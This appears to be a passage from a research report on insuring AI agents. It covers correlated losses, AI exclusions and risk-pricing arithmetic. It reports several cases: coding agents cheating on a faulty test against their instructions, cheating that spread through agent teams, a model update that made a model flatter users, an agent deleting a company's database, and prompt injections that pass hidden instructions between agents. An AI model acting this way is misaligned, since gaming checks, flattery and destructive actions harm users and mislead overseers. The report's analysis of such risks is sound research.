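To find out whether scores predict losses, researchers would have to record the scores before the losses happen. They could recruit several hundred businesses that use agents for the same job, such as issuing refunds. An independent body would test each agent, score its past activity logs, and publish its predictions in a file that can't be changed before the policies began. Over the next year, insurers would record every loss, including those too small to claim, and the number of changes each agent made to live systems.

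The researchers would then check whether agents with worse scores caused larger losses, and whether a group with predicted losses of $100,000 actually lost about that much. An insurer needs both, because a score that ranks agents correctly can still produce premiums that are ten times too low. The researchers would also have to check whether tests and activity logs made the price more accurate than one based only on the type of task and the amount of use. If they didn't, customers would be paying for inspections that did not improve the price.

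The study would have to include agents that failed the tests, because if insurers covered only agents with high scores, the researchers could not learn whether low scores predicted losses. The researchers would also have to record each change of model and test the new version before counting its losses.

Such a study would be large but possible. Suppose agents cause two losses per million live changes, as in the earlier example, and the half with worse scores cause losses twice as often as the other half. The researchers would need roughly 75 losses, or about 37 million changes, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each business makes 40,000 changes a year, they would need a year of data from more than 900 businesses, which is probably more than any one insurer of agents could supply. Several insurers would have to pool their claims and share the results with competitors.

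## Writing cover for failures that strike many customers at once

An insurer could correctly price cover for each of 900 businesses' AI agents and still go bankrupt if most of those agents ran on the same model, because one fault in it could produce hundreds of claims in a day. Actuaries call this a correlated loss, or accumulation risk. It is one reason the policies now on sale for AI agents have low limits and some insurers are excluding AI from their older policies.

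### Silent cover and exclusions

Most insurance for AI agents is silent coverage, which exists only because an older policy neither mentions nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents. Insurers did not price this risk, and many do not know how much of it they hold.

Something similar happened with hacking. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers found about twenty years ago that ordinary property and liability policies were covering data breaches, a risk nobody had priced. They excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

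Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to do the same for AI with three standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry. The forms change commercial general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a description of each form from Verisk, the office's parent company.

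| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the cover for products and completed work |

Insurers can choose whether to use the forms. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission, and Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusion forms filed so far. These filings do not show how many policies now contain an exclusion.

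The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Any agent built on a language model fits that definition, but other systems may not. Lyons gives the example of a factory's vision system that passes a whole run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims. If the system only sorts parts into good and bad, a court might decide that it does not create content or responses, and the insurer would have to pay. The words "arising out of" could also exclude losses in which AI played a minor part. If an engineer used a chatbot to check the drawings for a staircase that later collapsed, the insurer and the engineer's firm could argue for years about whether the injuries arose out of the chatbot's answer.

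The three forms would make little difference to a company like PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its database, because standard general liability policies do not count data as property. Such a company would claim on its cyber policy or its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional and technology services. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an exclusion for errors and omissions policies too, which applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. A business with that exclusion would have to pay its customers' claims itself.

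Some British insurers are instead rewriting their policies to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In the United States, Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's view that many companies have lost cover for AI without buying a replacement. Kenneally's company sells underwriting evidence to insurers, so it would benefit if they started selling replacement cover.

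### The first policies for agents

In February 2026 ElevenLabs announced the first policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. It covers losses such as those from a voice agent giving a customer incorrect information. This is affirmative coverage, meaning that the policy explicitly covers AI. The announcement doesn't give the policy's limit or price.

AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million. Customers have deployed more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform. If a single $50 million policy had to pay for a fault in all three million, it would provide about $17 for each agent.

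*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) maps 55 threats from AI against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They offered cover in 243, excluded it in 91, and had silent or unclear policies in the other 127. The map relies largely on marketing material and regulatory filings, so it counts what insurers advertise. Leung and colleagues expect that reading the actual contracts would reduce the number of combinations with cover.

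Their catalogue lists maximum limits for two of the liability products, $50 million for AIUC's and $25 million for one from Armilla, but no premiums. Trout and colleagues call the current products expensive and say the largest companies will need limits ten to a hundred times higher.

Some of the products cover poor performance rather than harm to other people. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees that AI suppliers give their customers. It charges by volume and limits what it pays on each guarantee. It can also use regular reports from the supplier to spot a run of similar failures before they become very expensive.

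Insurers' coverage has little to do with which failures are most common. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, none of which involved model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real-world conditions diverge from a model's training data. Yet seven products cover drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent type of incident. Drift may be more common than the study suggests, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

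None of the 26 products publicly covers the combined losses when one model provider's failure hits many policyholders.

### How a shared fault breaks the pool

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of its agent.

Expected claims: 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million a year

This total is the same whether the agents fail separately or together, but the typical deviation from it, which statisticians call the standard deviation, is very different:

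Separate failures: √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million = $3.1 million

One fault that hits everyone: √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1 billion = $99.5 million

If the agents fail separately, the insurer will pay between 4 and 16 claims in most years. If they all fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. The insurer would need a century of premiums to cover that loss, but the fault could occur in the first year.

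Finding more customers solves the problem only when failures are separate.

| Customers | Expected claims | Typical deviation, separate failures | Typical deviation, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $3.1 million (31%) | $99.5 million (995%) |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $31 million (3%) | $9.95 billion (995%) |

Xu and colleagues give a general formula for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim per customer approaches:

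q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

Here q is the chance of a shared failure in a given year, S is the average claim per customer when one happens, and I is the average in other years. With a q of 1%, an S of $1 million and an I of zero, the standard deviation is $99,500 per customer, or $99.5 million for 1,000 customers. The standard deviation per customer does not depend on the number of customers, so an insurer cannot reduce this part of the risk per customer by adding more of them.

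A fault shared by many customers can cause most of the variation in an insurer's annual claims even when it adds little to the expected total. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Each year, each customer has a 0.9% chance of an ordinary $1 million loss, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that costs every customer $1 million. Expected claims are about $10 million a year, and only a tenth of that comes from the shared fault. But the standard deviation is about $31 million, ten times what it would be if customers' losses were independent.

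### How many customers share a model

Trout and colleagues say that more than 80% of deployments run on three companies' models, but this figure is less precise than it sounds. Elsewhere in their report, they describe it as a share of the market for business access to models, and they say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same three providers. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of business usage, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%.

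These shares give a rough idea of how much an insurer gains when its customers use different providers. Suppose the 1,000 customers are divided in those proportions, each of the three providers has its own 1% chance of a fault that hits all its customers, and the remaining 230 customers fail separately. The standard deviation falls from $99.5 million to about $45 million, which is still 14 times what it would be if every customer failed separately.

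Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build agents keep a second provider's model as a backup. This helps when the first model stops working, because the agent maker notices and switches, but not when the model keeps running and makes mistakes that nobody has spotted. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had started flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Anyone using it that week had the altered model, which ran without crashing or showing an error.

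Agents can also share a weakness without sharing a model. Three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A single court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something their agents have done for years.

### Failures that spread between agents

A fault that starts in some agents can spread to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents a problem with a test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% when they worked in teams and saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

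Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

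The networks all ran on one model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When the agents in the networks moved to a second problem, none of 3,055 cheated.

The clearest lesson for insurers is that testing an agent alone can greatly understate how often it will cheat in a team. An underwriter who tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own would expect 7 cheats in every 100 attempts, but could get 94 if the customer put it in a team. The experiments are weaker evidence that failures would strike many customers at once, because a network of 256 agents could all belong to one business with one policy. To cause claims across many policies, bad behaviour would have to spread between companies, perhaps through software libraries that their agents both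 read and edit. Vaid did not test whether this happens. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among groups of agents full time.

### Why a taxi fleet is easier to cover

The cars in a driverless taxi fleet also share software, and they can all fail at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo taxis stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

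The stalled cars caused a lot of inconvenience, but a fleet-wide fault usually costs an insurer much less than a shared fault in the 1,000 agents would. A car with faulty software crashes only when it meets a situation the software mishandles. At the rate and average payout used earlier, Waymo's injury claims would come to about $9,000 a week. If a bad update made them ten times as frequent for a week before Waymo withdrew it, the extra claims would cost about $83,000. A single crash could cost far more, as the $243 million verdict against Tesla shows, but it can injure only people near the car.

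Three limits keep a fleet's losses down. A regulator allows the cars to drive only in certain places, the company can stop them all from a central office, and each crash does a limited amount of physical damage. AI agents could have versions of all three limits.

For an AI agent, the equivalent of a licensed area is a set of permissions enforced by software outside the model. This is the most practical limit to copy, because each deployer can set it and an insurer can check it. But it makes agents less useful, since much of their value comes from being able to do unexpected jobs.

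A central stop would be harder to reproduce for AI agents, because a model provider can withdraw a faulty model from its own service but cannot switch off downloaded copies. Stopping can also be expensive. If a provider switched off a model that 320 of the 1,000 customers depended on, and each lost $50,000 of business while it was off, the stop would cost $16 million, which would still be worth it to prevent $320 million of losses. A cheaper precaution would be to release each new model to 1% of customers first. A fault that appeared immediately would then cost ten of the 1,000 customers $1 million each, or $10 million instead of $1 billion.

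Damage limits have to apply to an agent's total activity. A refund agent that can pay no more than $200 at a time could still issue 10,000 wrong refunds overnight and lose $2 million. A daily cap of $20,000 would prevent that. Requiring a person to approve anything above the cap would help with isolated mistakes, but a shared fault could send thousands of requests to the same few people, much as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

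### Deliberate attackers

An accidental fault appears when an agent happens to meet the situation that triggers it, whereas an attacker looks for a weakness that many agents share and can exploit it in all of them before anyone has a fix.

An attacker could also target a fleet of vehicles, which weakens the comparison. If someone took control of all 4,488 Waymo taxis and each taxi injured one person, that single event would produce about $131 million in claims at the average payout, and much more if people died.

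Attackers have more ways to reach agents, because agents read emails, web pages and documents from strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in one of these and the agent follows them. Researchers have built versions that also make the agent pass the instructions on to other agents. Trout and colleagues report that these versions had appeared only in demonstrations and had not caused a major loss. They add that frequent updates help, because a weakness may disappear when developers replace the software.

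AI is also making security flaws easier to find. Mozilla, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, fixed 423 of them in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. Defenders used the model first in that case, but an attacker with a similar model could search for flaws in the software that agents use.

Permissions and daily caps protect against attacks as well as accidents. A gradual release protects only against accidents, because an attacker can wait until every customer has the new version. A central stop would become a target, since anyone who could trigger it could shut down thousands of businesses.

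### What each form of protection costs

Insurers mainly control correlated losses with low limits and exclusions. If the insurer in the earlier example reduced its limit from $1 million to $100,000, its worst year would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion, and its customers would bear the other $900 million. But a limit on each policy does not cap the total unless the insurer also restricts the number of policies. Twenty policies at AIUC's maximum of $50 million would expose their insurers to $1 billion.

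An insurer could also cap its total payout for any one provider's failure. Leung and colleagues expect such caps to be among the first new terms to appear. With a cap of $50 million and losses of $1 billion, each customer would receive five cents for every dollar it lost. Customers could not tell from their own policies how much they would get, because that would depend on how many others had claims.

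Caps lead to arguments about what counts as one event. Suppose a faulty refund agent overpays 1,000 people by $5,000 each. The policy has a $1,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per event, and a $5 million limit per year. If the overpayments count as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 1,000 events, it pays $4,000 for each, a total of $4 million. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should state in advance whether, for example, similar errors from one bad dataset count as one event.

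They also recommend excluding losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. This protects the insurer from the largest shared faults but leaves customers without cover for something they cannot control. Their examples of such failures include hallucinations, in which a model invents facts, but these are among the main risks that the new policies are meant to cover. An insurer would have to word the exclusion carefully to avoid removing most of the cover it had sold.

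The exclusion would also be hard to apply. After a loss like PocketOS's, the insurer could blame the model while the customer blamed another supplier. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to decide which was at fault.

An insurer that keeps the risk must hold enough capital to pay claims in a bad year. European rules require enough for all but the worst year in 200. Suppose investors want an extra 10% a year for putting their money at risk. If the 1,000 agents failed independently, the insurer would need about $9 million beyond its expected claims. That would cost $900 a customer, making the premium $10,900 before expenses. If a shared fault made them all fail together, the insurer would need $990 million, and the premium would be $109,000. Few businesses would pay that to cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

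The European rule would not require an insurer to hold enough money for a rarer fault. In the example where the shared fault had a one-in-1,000 chance, an insurer could meet the rule with about $18 million in total and charge about $10,800. The insurer would look sound every year until the fault occurred, when it would owe $1 billion.

Insurers can pass large losses to reinsurers. A reinsurer that covers storms in Florida and Japan relies on the two places rarely having their worst year together. Spreading AI customers around the world does not help in the same way, because a shared model could fail in both places on the same afternoon. It would help to cover AI failures alongside unrelated disasters. A reinsurer covering 100 unrelated disasters, each with a 1% annual chance of costing $1 billion, would expect about $1 billion in claims a year, with a standard deviation of about the same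 size. If it covered only one of them, the standard deviation would be about ten times its expected claims. But the reinsurer would have to know that the chance of the AI disaster was roughly 1%, and nobody has the data to estimate that.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors, who lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has found a suitable definition of an AI disaster. For example, a bond that paid out when an AI provider was offline for 12 hours would pay nothing if the provider's model stayed online and sent money to the wrong accounts.

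### Mutuals and state backstops

Trout and colleagues propose that the developers of the most advanced models should insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. American nuclear power companies have one. Its members have good reason to inspect each other's plants, because they share the cost of an accident and a disaster at one plant would damage every member's reputation.

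An AI mutual would have few members to share the cost. If three companies divided a $30 billion loss equally, each would pay $10 billion. Present contracts also usually limit what a model provider owes its business customers, so the mutual would have little to pay for. Lawmakers would have to make providers liable for the 1,000 customers' losses before the mutual could cover them.

Trout and colleagues look to governments to cover the largest losses. They think private insurers and reinsurers could survive a disaster costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, but not much more. In American nuclear insurance, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident's costs, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest.

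A state backstop can keep insurers from withdrawing in a panic. After the 2001 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted large construction projects whose lenders required the cover. Congress created a federal programme to bring insurers back. But a backstop leaves taxpayers bearing a risk that companies create. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straightforward subsidy and cite evidence that it made policyholders less careful. A government could charge developers for the backstop and require safety measures in return, but it would have to set the price with no more data than private insurers have. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of these arrangements to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

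### Whether low compulsory limits are worth having

If lawmakers make insurance for agents compulsory and require high limits, few insurers will be able to offer it, but with low limits the insurance will pay for small losses and leave large ones unpriced. In the example of 1,000 customers, a compulsory limit of $100,000 would make the expected claim $1,000 a customer, although the expected loss is $10,000. Customers' premiums would then reflect only a tenth of the benefit of preventing a shared fault, so the provider would have less reason to spend money on prevention.

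The usual reply is that small losses matter to the people who suffer them. Cover of $100,000 would be enough for many of PocketOS's car rental customers if an agent deleted their bookings. Insurers would also start collecting claims data and inspecting permissions and backups, precautions that reduce large losses as well as small ones.

This is a good argument for paying victims but a poor one for pricing. An insurer could learn from a thousand small claims how often agents delete the wrong file, but it would learn very little about the chance that a new model will fail everywhere on the same day. Waymo's ordinary crashes are similarly little help in estimating the chance of a $243 million verdict.

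British motor insurers can accept unlimited liability for death and injury because drivers mostly crash one at a time. Until something equally reliable limits how many AI agents can fail together, a compulsory policy for them would need a low cap on payouts. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays for losses above the cap, and make that party contribute in advance.
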